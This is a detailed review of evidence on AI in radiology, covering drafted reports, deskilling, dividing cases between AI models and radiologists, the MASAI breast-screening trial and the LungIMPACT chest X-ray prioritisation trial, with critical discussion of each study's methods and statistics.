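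Other studies of similar software have found no gain in speed either. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports a Yale study in which AI triage of these scans did not shorten the time to a report or the hospital stay. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an earlier emergency department study that found similar results nine months after the software was introduced.

The researchers plan two analyses that could give better evidence about cause and effect. One uses the sites' different start dates to compare a site that had the AI model with one that was still waiting for it in the same month. This should remove the effects of changes that affected every site equally. However, the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all started within two weeks of each other, so only the smaller sites can serve as a comparison for them. The pandemic may also have affected small and large hospitals differently.

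The other analysis compares radiologists who accept most of the AI model's flags with those who reject many. If each scan in an emergency department goes to whoever is free, the two groups will have similar patients, so differences in later clots, bleeding or deaths would help show whose decisions were better. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also plan to estimate how the AI model affects radiologists' diagnostic skill and how they weigh misses against false alarms.

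### When the AI model drafts the report

Newer AI models draft the whole report, which the radiologist then edits. A radiologist who sees a 30% probability of pneumothorax still has to decide what to write, whereas a drafted "No pneumothorax" stays in the report unless the radiologist changes it. The drafted sentence also doesn't show whether the model assigned pneumothorax a very low probability or a fairly high one, so the radiologist can't tell how much weight to give it. If the model missed a finding, the draft may not mention it, and the radiologist has to find it in the image.

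Drafts are attractive because they can save work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that alerts often add work, since radiologists have to check each one.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured the time saved in live use at a 12-hospital health system. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the tool. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no similar change, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the difference.

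Radiologists chose when to use a draft by selecting a template, rather than being randomly assigned to use one. The earlier X-rays used for comparison were the most recent ones they had read. If radiologists skipped the template for difficult X-rays, the comparison overstates the saving. They edited the drafts before signing, making about 31 word changes for every 100 words of the draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other X-rays.

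Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had two junior radiologists report every X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without, so both groups had the same cases. In 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, reports took 121 seconds with a draft and 148 without, a reduction of 18.3%. But different radiologists wrote the two reports, and the statistical test accounted only for variation between patients, so faster writers in the group with drafts could explain part of the difference.

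Time savings also vary from person to person. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, the AI model suggested the next few words while the radiologist typed. One of the three radiologists was 27% faster with it and another was 9% slower, though the slowdown could be due to chance. The average saving of 7.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

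The same study reports that radiologists took 18% less time on complex X-rays with AI, but it measured complexity by how long the radiologist had taken without AI. Reports that happened to take unusually long without AI would usually be quicker a second time even without it. Reports that had been quick without AI took 13% longer with it, as expected if the times were regressing to the mean.

### Errors that remain and errors that drafts add

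Unedited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports now contain only somewhat more errors than radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one omission in 12.7% of drafts and 8.0% of the original reports. They found an incorrect sentence in 12.3% of drafts and 11.0% of originals, a difference that could be due to chance. In a large comparison in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers likewise accepted slightly fewer of the AI model's preliminary reports (70.5%) than of radiologists' reports (73.3%).

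Drafts for CT scans are less reliable than drafts for chest X-rays. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with a template that described every patient as normal. Most of the CT models left a larger number of significant errors than the template, because they invented more findings than they correctly reported. Several chest X-ray models did better than the template.

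For patients, the final report matters more than the draft. Suppose that drafts omit a finding in 127 of 1,000 chest X-rays, and that radiologists working alone omit a finding in 80 of the same 1,000. If radiologists who edit the drafts add no omissions of their own, they must correct at least 48 of the 127 (38%) to omit fewer findings than they would working alone. This should be easy for a radiologist who examines the image before reading the draft, but harder for one who reads the draft first and looks at the image only to confirm it.

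Huang and colleagues found no sign that drafts made the final reports worse. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and rated the two kinds similarly for clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with a draft and 16 of the earlier ones. Counting corrections is a weak test because it misses errors that nobody notices.

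The review was also too small to rule out a modest rise in serious errors. According to *RADAR* (2026), discrepancies occur in about 3% to 5% of routine readings. Researchers would need about 1,900 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, but Huang and colleagues had 400.

In Bai and colleagues' study, experts rated the juniors' reports 4.12 without a draft and 4.36 with one. The ratings also varied less with a draft, which suggests that drafts mainly prevented poor reports. A senior radiologist revised every report before it reached the treating doctor, so patients may not have noticed any difference. The result might be less reassuring without that review, because the juniors would have been the last to check the draft.

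The largest reported gain in quality comes from Aidoc, the developer of First Read, an investigational AI model that drafts reports. On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released results from what it calls a preliminary study. Reviewers used a scale adapted from RADPEER, on which a radiologist records whether they agree with a colleague's report and whether any error is likely to matter clinically (*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, 2025). According to the announcement, reprinted in Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the reviewers did not know which of the more than 20,000 reports had been written with First Read. They found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-ray reports, the rates were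 3.3% with it and 4.8% without it.

With so many reports, chance is unlikely to explain the lower discrepancy rate. But if radiologists used First Read more often for simple scans, or if better radiologists used it more often, the rate would be lower even if the drafts had no effect. Until Aidoc publishes the full methods, the smaller study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence, and it found no improvement in accuracy.

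### Losing skill after routine use

A radiologist who relies on an AI model every day may get worse at reading images without it. This would matter when the software stops working, and also when it is running, because a less skilled radiologist would catch fewer of its errors.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI model to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6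 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so lack of training can't explain the result.

The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to point out growths. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so other changes could have lowered the detection rate. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors were busier, with 1,382 examinations after AI was introduced, including those done with AI. Even with AI, the detection rate was only about 25%, lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. If loss of skill were the whole explanation, we might expect the AI model to make up for more of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether an effect would grow, or disappear once doctors noticed it.

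None of the radiology deployments described here provides equally direct evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Radiologists in the mammography experiments did worse when the AI model's suggestion was wrong, but this shows that a suggestion on the screen influenced them, not that they had lost skill. To detect a lasting loss, researchers need readings made without AI by radiologists who normally use it. The pulmonary embolism data may contain some, since 14% of scans after the rollout have no recorded AI prediction. If the predictions are missing for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as a software failure, a panel could reread those scans and compare the radiologists' error rate with the rate before 2019.

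## Dividing the reading between AI model and radiologist

In the deployments described so far, a clinician remained responsible for every case. A hospital could instead let the AI model decide some cases alone, give others to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and have the two work together on the rest. Researchers call this delegation. It can save radiologists' time, and can reduce errors if the model and the radiologist do better on different cases.

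### What a reading costs and what it prevents

Agarwal and colleagues used the readings from their experiment with 227 radiologists to work out the best division. Their rule looks only at the AI model's probability for a finding and chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × L + C.

L is the expected loss from wrong decisions at that probability, measured in missed diagnoses. A false alarm counts as half a miss, as it did for the median radiologist. m is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. Agarwal and colleagues set C at zero for the AI model alone and at $10 per patient for a radiologist with or without the AI prediction, because predictions did not make radiologists faster.

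Suppose a missed diagnosis costs $1,000 and the AI model is well calibrated. If it gives a 3% probability, a negative call will miss 3 diagnoses per 100 patients, an expected loss of 0.03. If it gives 40%, a positive call is better, with a 60% chance of a false alarm and an expected loss of 0.30. With invented losses for the radiologist, the total costs might be:

| | AI model gives 3% | AI model gives 40% |
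|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | $30 | $300 |
| Radiologist alone | 0.04 × $1,000 + $10 = $50 | 0.20 × $1,000 + $10 = $210 |
| Radiologist with AI model | 0.035 × $1,000 + $10 = $45 | 0.22 × $1,000 + $10 = $230 |

The AI model should decide the first case alone, and the radiologist should decide the second without seeing the prediction. At this value of m, a reading is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one missed diagnosis, or more than two false alarms, per 100 patients.

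Agarwal and colleagues focused on airspace opacity. Radiologists working without AI took 2.8 minutes per patient and made errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 patients. The division of cases with the fewest errors improved on that error rate and saved $4.90 per patient in reading time, because the AI model decided about half the cases alone.

If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI model should decide almost every case. Radiologists should read more cases as that cost rises, but never more than 51%, because the AI model alone makes better decisions in the rest, even if the radiologist's time is free. Radiologists should read most of their cases without seeing the AI model's prediction.

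An ideal Bayesian would work with the AI model far more often. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, only 21% of cases would go to the AI model alone, because in those cases the Bayesian's reading would not change the decision. The difference comes from radiologists' errors in combining predictions with their own judgment, so training that corrected these errors would change the best division.

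The 51% applies to a single finding. A hospital could probably automate fewer whole X-rays, because an X-ray on which the AI model rules out an opacity with high confidence may still need a radiologist if the model's prediction about the heart is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test the rule on new patients, or check whether radiologists would read differently if they received only the cases with uncertain AI predictions.

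### Learning from past cases when to defer

It may seem simpler to follow whichever party is more confident in each case. This can fail even when both are well calibrated, as in this invented group of 150 patients:

| AI model's probability | Radiologist's probability | Patients | With disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |

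With a threshold of 50%, the AI model and the radiologist each make the correct call for 120 patients. Following the more confident party gives only 110 correct calls, because the more confident party is wrong whenever they disagree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

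The theorem assumes that we know nothing about how the two sets of answers are related. A hospital can learn this relationship from past cases. In the example, it would learn that patients are healthy when the two parties disagree.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learns from past cases when to accept an AI model's answer and when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer. Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer* describes how it learns whether the model or the clinician is more accurate at each score. Suppose that on past X-rays with scores below 5%, the model was right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, but on those with scores between 30% and 60%, the model was right 65% of the time and clinicians 80%. CoDoC would accept the model's answer for a new X-ray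 in the lower range and defer to a clinician for one in the higher range. It doesn't need the image, so it can work with models from different manufacturers.

On stored mammograms from the UK screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. It also improved accuracy in screening for tuberculosis. Google DeepMind (2023) calls these settings hypothetical because the researchers used existing opinions to work out what would have happened. A later system for grading liver scarring on CT scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. The model was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis.

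These savings would hold only if clinicians were as accurate on the deferred cases as they were when they read everything. Their accuracy may change, because disease is more common among the cases left after the AI model clears the easy ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model clears 600 patients, one of whom has it. Of the 400 who remain, 49 have pneumonia, or 12% instead of 5%. Radiologists who don't know about this increase may be too slow to suspect pneumonia, and those who do may read more carefully than before.

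### Predicting how people will respond

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method that accounts for such changes. They measure V(x), the share of decisions people get right after seeing a calibrated AI probability x. If people become careless when the AI model is confident, or give its prediction too little weight, V(x) already includes the effect, so the designer doesn't need to know which happened.

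Following the AI model gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is therefore to automate a case if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

For example, if the AI model gives 95% and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, the model should decide alone. If it gives 60% and people are then right 72% of the time, a person should decide. V is called a sufficient statistic because the designer needs no other information about people's behaviour to find the best rule. The designer can also use V to predict the results of rules that nobody has tried, such as showing people only whether a case is "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely".

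Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on people recruited online, who judged whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o. They estimated V in one experiment and used it to predict accuracy under five rules in another experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured.

The best rule automated the cases in which the AI model was confident and gave people the rest, along with the model's probability. Hiding the probability in those cases made almost no difference. But when people had to make every decision, they did significantly better if they could see the probabilities. People put in less effort when the AI model was confident, but this reduced the quality of their own information only slightly.

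The best division also depends on the AI model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best rule would then give people far fewer statements, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI model alone.

The method may predict radiologists' behaviour less well than that of the participants in the fact-checking experiment. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is unlikely to hold if their own information overlaps heavily with the AI model's. In the experiment, the participants' assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI model's, both among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20). A radiologist and an image model look at the same X-ray, so their judgments probably overlap more. The participants also learned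 the correct answer after every statement, whereas radiologists usually don't get such feedback.

### The MASAI trial

The main patient trial of divided reading took place in breast screening in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers the first misses. The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested whether an AI model could select which mammograms need a second reader.

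*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammograms to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the model gave a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look at the images.

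The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one, over two years of follow-up.

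| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost no additional false positives. Only 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group had a score of 10, so most of the saving came from dropping the second reading for the others. Working time may have fallen by less than 44%, since mammograms with low scores are probably quicker to read.

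The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because they show whether screening missed a cancer that soon mattered. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

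The additional cancers are harder to interpret. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the extra 65 may be cancers that doctors will find later in the other group. Others may be cancers that would never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 additional cancers detected at screening were invasive and that the lowest-risk type of non-invasive cancer did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds should give a clearer answer, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

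In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists in the AI group could see the model's score as they read, so the trial does not show that the model and radiologist should work separately. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to high-risk mammograms and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The trial had no group in which the model chose the number of readers but radiologists couldn't see its scores and marks, so we can't tell how much choosing the number of readers contributed and how much showing the scores and marks did.

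Other studies have tested replacing more of the radiologists' reading with AI. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports Swedish findings that an AI model performed as well as two radiologists, whether the model read alone or with one radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of stored images in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Gommers told ecancer that the MASAI results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

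A software update can also change which exams a rule sends to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. With the newer version, 93.5% of the cancers found at screening received a score of 10, up from 87.1%, so the same rule would send more of them to two readers. About 45% of interval cancers received a score of 10 with either version, so more than half would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule.

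The UK is preparing a much larger trial called EDITH. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that EDITH will test five AI platforms, while MASAI used one AI model and one type of mammography machine. The registration still listed the trial as not yet recruiting in November 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the news that recruitment will begin but warns that the trial won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

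### From mammograms to chest X-rays

Breast screening is unusually well suited to dividing the work. Radiologists look for one disease in women who mostly have no symptoms, and every mammogram shows the same standard views. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a cancer registry records most of the cancers that screening missed. A chest X-ray, by contrast, may show any of dozens of conditions, many of which have no definitive test, and the patient is often already ill. It would therefore be harder for a hospital to learn which chest X-rays the AI model gets wrong.

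MASAI also kept a radiologist reading every mammogram, and removed only the second reader from most of them. Many hospitals have only one radiologist read each chest X-ray, so automating a report would leave no radiologist reading the image. MASAI's results therefore cannot show that automating chest X-ray reports is safe.

X-rays that look normal are the obvious candidates for automation. A hospital that wants to report them without a radiologist has to weigh the share of X-rays it can remove from the queue against the findings it will miss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show an important finding, and the hospital is choosing between two thresholds:

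| Threshold for a normal report | X-rays reported by AI alone | Important findings missed | Sensitivity for important findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Looser | 300 | 10 | 95% |

The looser threshold removes three times as many X-rays but misses ten times as many important findings. Even at a sensitivity of 95%, one in 30 of the automated reports would wrongly describe a patient as normal. The hospital would also need to know how many of the ten findings its radiologists would have missed.

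Agarwal and colleagues' results give some support to automating such cases. When the AI model gave a finding a probability below 20%, its predictions were closer to the expert panel's answer than the estimates of radiologists who had seen its predictions. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which favours very low probabilities. The result also concerns one finding at a time, while a report that calls an image normal has to be right about every finding. CheXpert's fourteen categories do not include free air under the diaphragm, for example, which can be a sign of a burst bowel.

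Another approach tries to predict when a radiologist would reject the AI model's answer. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) tested this with data from a chest X-ray tool in clinical use. Radiologists disagreed with the tool 6.5% of the time on average. Sending them only the likely disagreements for review was expected to reduce clinicians' workload by only 4.8%. The study concludes that the method still needs to raise fewer false warnings of disagreement.

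In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues still described FDA-approved tools as mainly aids to clinicians, but the product survey they cite is from 2020.

### The dispute over separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on CheXNet and on the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in 2025 for giving AI models and radiologists separate roles. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from that experiment, in which the predictions made radiologists neither faster nor more accurate on average. A hospital would have paid for both the model and the radiologist without any benefit. Separate roles would give radiologists more time for the cases where they do better than the model. Wrong predictions also wouldn't mislead them, at least in the cases they read alone.

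Supporters of joint work can reply that this evidence comes from one older AI model and from radiologists who had little chance to learn to use it. If radiologists could learn to combine the model's predictions with their own readings correctly, separating the roles would waste information. MASAI suggests that radiologists can do well when they see an AI model's scores, though the gain might have been as large if they hadn't seen them.

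The most serious objection to AI-only reports is that the model lacks contextual information, such as whether the patient has been coughing up blood. A hospital could have a radiologist read the images of every patient with certain symptoms, whatever the AI model's score. This would work only if the referring doctor had written the symptoms down, and many notes are too brief. Developers could also train models on patients' histories, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that large collections of histories are hard to build because someone has to check the text by hand to protect privacy.

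A model may have seen too few examples of rare findings to recognise them, and its overall sensitivity will hardly change even if it misses them all. If radiologists checked a random sample of 3,000 automated reports and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A hospital that automates 50,000 reports a year could then have up to about 50 serious errors annually. Radiologists would therefore have to keep checking reports for as long as the hospital uses the model, which reduces the saving.

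Liability also gives hospitals a reason to have a radiologist read every image. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors have no legal duty to follow an AI model just because it is more accurate on average, and that clinicians who use software to sort cases are still responsible for missed findings. A radiologist could then be liable for a report they never saw. Hospitals and developers could agree in advance who is responsible for automated reports. Requiring a radiologist to sign every report makes responsibility clearer, but it protects patients only if the radiologist has time to examine the image.

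Automation would also leave radiologists with a harder caseload. Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays are clearly normal and take one minute each to read, while the other 600 take three minutes each, for a total of 2,200 minutes. If the AI model reports 300 of the normal ones, radiologists read 30% fewer X-rays but spend only 14% less time reading, so a hospital should base staffing on the minutes saved rather than the number of X-rays removed. Radiologists also lose the easy cases that give them a break, and trainees lose chances to learn what a normal chest looks like. A hospital could offset some of this by shortening sessions and keeping normal X-rays for training.

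## A randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation in England

A hospital can also have a human write every report and use the AI model only to choose which X-rays the human reads first. If suspicious X-rays move to the front of the queue, patients with lung cancer might get a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a trial of this approach at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals.

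The trial's analysis included 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The AI model, qXR, checks for 29 kinds of abnormality. On some days, it sent a notification to the reporting queue for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. On the other days, X-rays kept their usual place in the queue. A radiologist, or a radiographer trained in interpretation, wrote every report.

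### Why the trial randomised days

Patients in a queue affect each other's waiting times. Suppose two people have X-rays on the same morning, and a coin toss gives only one of them priority. Moving that person's X-ray forward pushes the other's back, so the difference between their waits would include a delay caused by the trial. This happens much less when all the X-rays from one day follow the same rule.

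Another reason, according to Woznitza and colleagues, is that staffing and capacity vary from day to day. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the five hospitals for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. They describe how the trial assigned five weekdays in each fortnight to prioritisation, which spread busy periods across both groups. The design also avoided asking each patient for consent, which might have drawn extra attention to their images. Notices explained how to opt out, and one patient did.

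Randomising days doesn't separate the groups completely. Reports on ordinary days took a median of 47 hours, so many of those X-rays were still waiting when the next day's flagged X-rays moved ahead of them. Reordering a queue can't shorten the average wait unless staff also read more X-rays. Prioritisation may therefore have lengthened the wait for X-rays from ordinary days, which would make it appear to save more time than it did.

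### Where the saved hours went

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
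| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very long waits than ordinary averages are. Only the time to the report changed significantly. The time to a CT scan, 53 days, is longer than the time to a cancer diagnosis because most of the 13,347 scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, as when a patient came to the emergency department months later with another problem. For X-rays that staff had coded as needing a CT scan, the median wait was six days with prioritisation and seven without, a difference that was also not significant.

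Prioritisation shortened the median time to a report by about 13 hours. If the whole saving had carried through to diagnosis, the median time to diagnosis would have fallen from 46 days to about 45.5. The saving may have been larger for flagged X-rays, since the 13-hour figure covers all X-rays, but even an instant report would have saved only about two days. Woznitza and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-day reduction. The confidence interval allows for a diagnosis up to 17% sooner, or about eight days, but it is hard to see how faster reports alone could have achieved that.

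Most of the delay comes after the report. If the next free CT appointment is on Thursday of the following week, a report written on Tuesday evening leads to the same appointment as one written on Wednesday morning. Under the NHS pathway for lung cancer, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the trial, 241 scans took place within 72 hours with prioritisation and 236 without it, and only 88 and 84, respectively, took place on the same day.

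One radiologist interviewed by Stavropoulou and colleagues worked at a hospital that lacked the capacity for same-day scans. The radiologist said that fitting them in would delay other patients: "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" Another of the five hospitals offered same-day scans before the AI model was introduced, so it had less to gain.

Prioritisation may have slightly increased the proportion of patients who had a CT scan within 14 days. With prioritisation, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) did, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) without. The median waits can't show this difference because they include only patients who had a scan. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce if patients were independent, but the trial randomised days rather than patients, and the mix of hospitals differed slightly between the groups. Prioritisation did not lead to a measurably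 earlier diagnosis or a lower stage of cancer.

An earlier trial, radioX, had a very different result. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions at a London hospital. In some sessions, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left. In the others, they had 24 hours to report it but took a median of one hour. Immediate reporting saved about an hour, yet the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it (p = 0.03).

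That hour mattered because the patient was still at the hospital. The hospital offered a same-day CT scan to everyone in the immediate group whose X-ray looked suspicious, and 15 of the trial's 49 patients with lung cancer had one. In LungIMPACT, three quarters of reports on priority days took more than 6.6 hours, when most patients had presumably gone home.

RadioX had only 27 cancers in one group and 22 in the other, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much time immediate reporting saves. It also tested the immediate report and the offer of a scan together, so it can't separate their effects. The trial's original outcome was time to treatment, not time to diagnosis. Still, a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, based on 11 cancers.

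Woznitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals introduce AI for these X-rays without prioritisation. They suggest that an AI flag could instead trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of further tests. In LungIMPACT, immediate review was optional in both groups. Woznitza and colleagues also cite an NHS trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 days after it introduced AI, but the trust redesigned its whole pathway at the same time.

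### AI marks in both groups

Everyone who wrote reports in LungIMPACT could see qXR's marks, whether or not it was a priority day. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, states that the trial tested only prioritisation. If the marks helped reporters notice more cancers, or misled them, this happened on both kinds of day, so the comparison would not show it. Doctors diagnosed 269 lung cancers in the priority group and 289 in the other, but these similar numbers are not evidence for or against AI advice.

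Woznitza and colleagues argue that their results on time to CT make them more confident that comparing AI with no AI would show no meaningful difference. The trial gives little support for this, because neither group worked without AI. A model that helped reporters find cancers they would otherwise have missed could bring those patients' CT scans forward by months, even if prioritising X-rays made no difference.

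In June, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029 as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. It cites early data that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases. Even if the software caused the whole improvement, LungIMPACT shows that faster reports do not always lead to faster diagnoses. More scanners might do more to shorten the wait after the report. In November, the department's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) described 125 additional scanners as part of an effort to provide a million more scans a year.

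The evidence needed to support using the software as a second reader alongside clinicians is still missing. NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, has asked for studies of how accurately clinicians identify suspected lung cancer when they use the software, and of how many CT scans its false positives lead to.

### When the AI model and the report disagreed

The AI model and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers at each hospital reviewed 26,505 of these. They skipped some of the less serious disagreements, such as those about the size of the heart.

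| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 21,511 | 57 |
| Referral for suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
| CT scan for a nodule | 559 | 52 |
| Other hospital care | 686 | 16 |
| Follow-up by the general practitioner | 3,077 | 21 |

The reviewers found nothing that needed action in 81% of the disagreements they reviewed, or 76% of all the disagreements. The trial's abstract gives 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, but that number includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The reviewed X-rays with actionable findings in the table add up to 4,994.

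The reports probably did not miss most of the 232 cancers in the second row. The trial counted a disagreement about any finding, so a report that described a tumour correctly would still appear in the table if the AI model had also marked an enlarged heart that the report did not mention. Many X-rays had several marks, some right and some wrong, so the AI model could be partly right even when the reviewers agreed with the report.

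In the disputed X-rays, reviewers judged 1,306 of the AI model's nodule marks correct and 5,783 false, or more than four false marks for each correct one. Reporters told the researchers that they could dismiss most false marks quickly. That limits the extra work, but reporters who get used to dismissing marks may also dismiss correct ones.

These figures don't measure the AI model's general accuracy, because the review left out the X-rays on which the model and the report agreed about everything. The model's specificity for opacities was only 40% in the review, but it would have been higher if the review had included the healthy patients whom both had cleared.

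### The 53 cancers with a normal report

After the trial, Woznitza and colleagues grouped all 558 lung cancers by whether the report described an abnormality on the X-ray and whether the AI model detected one.

| Report | AI model | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

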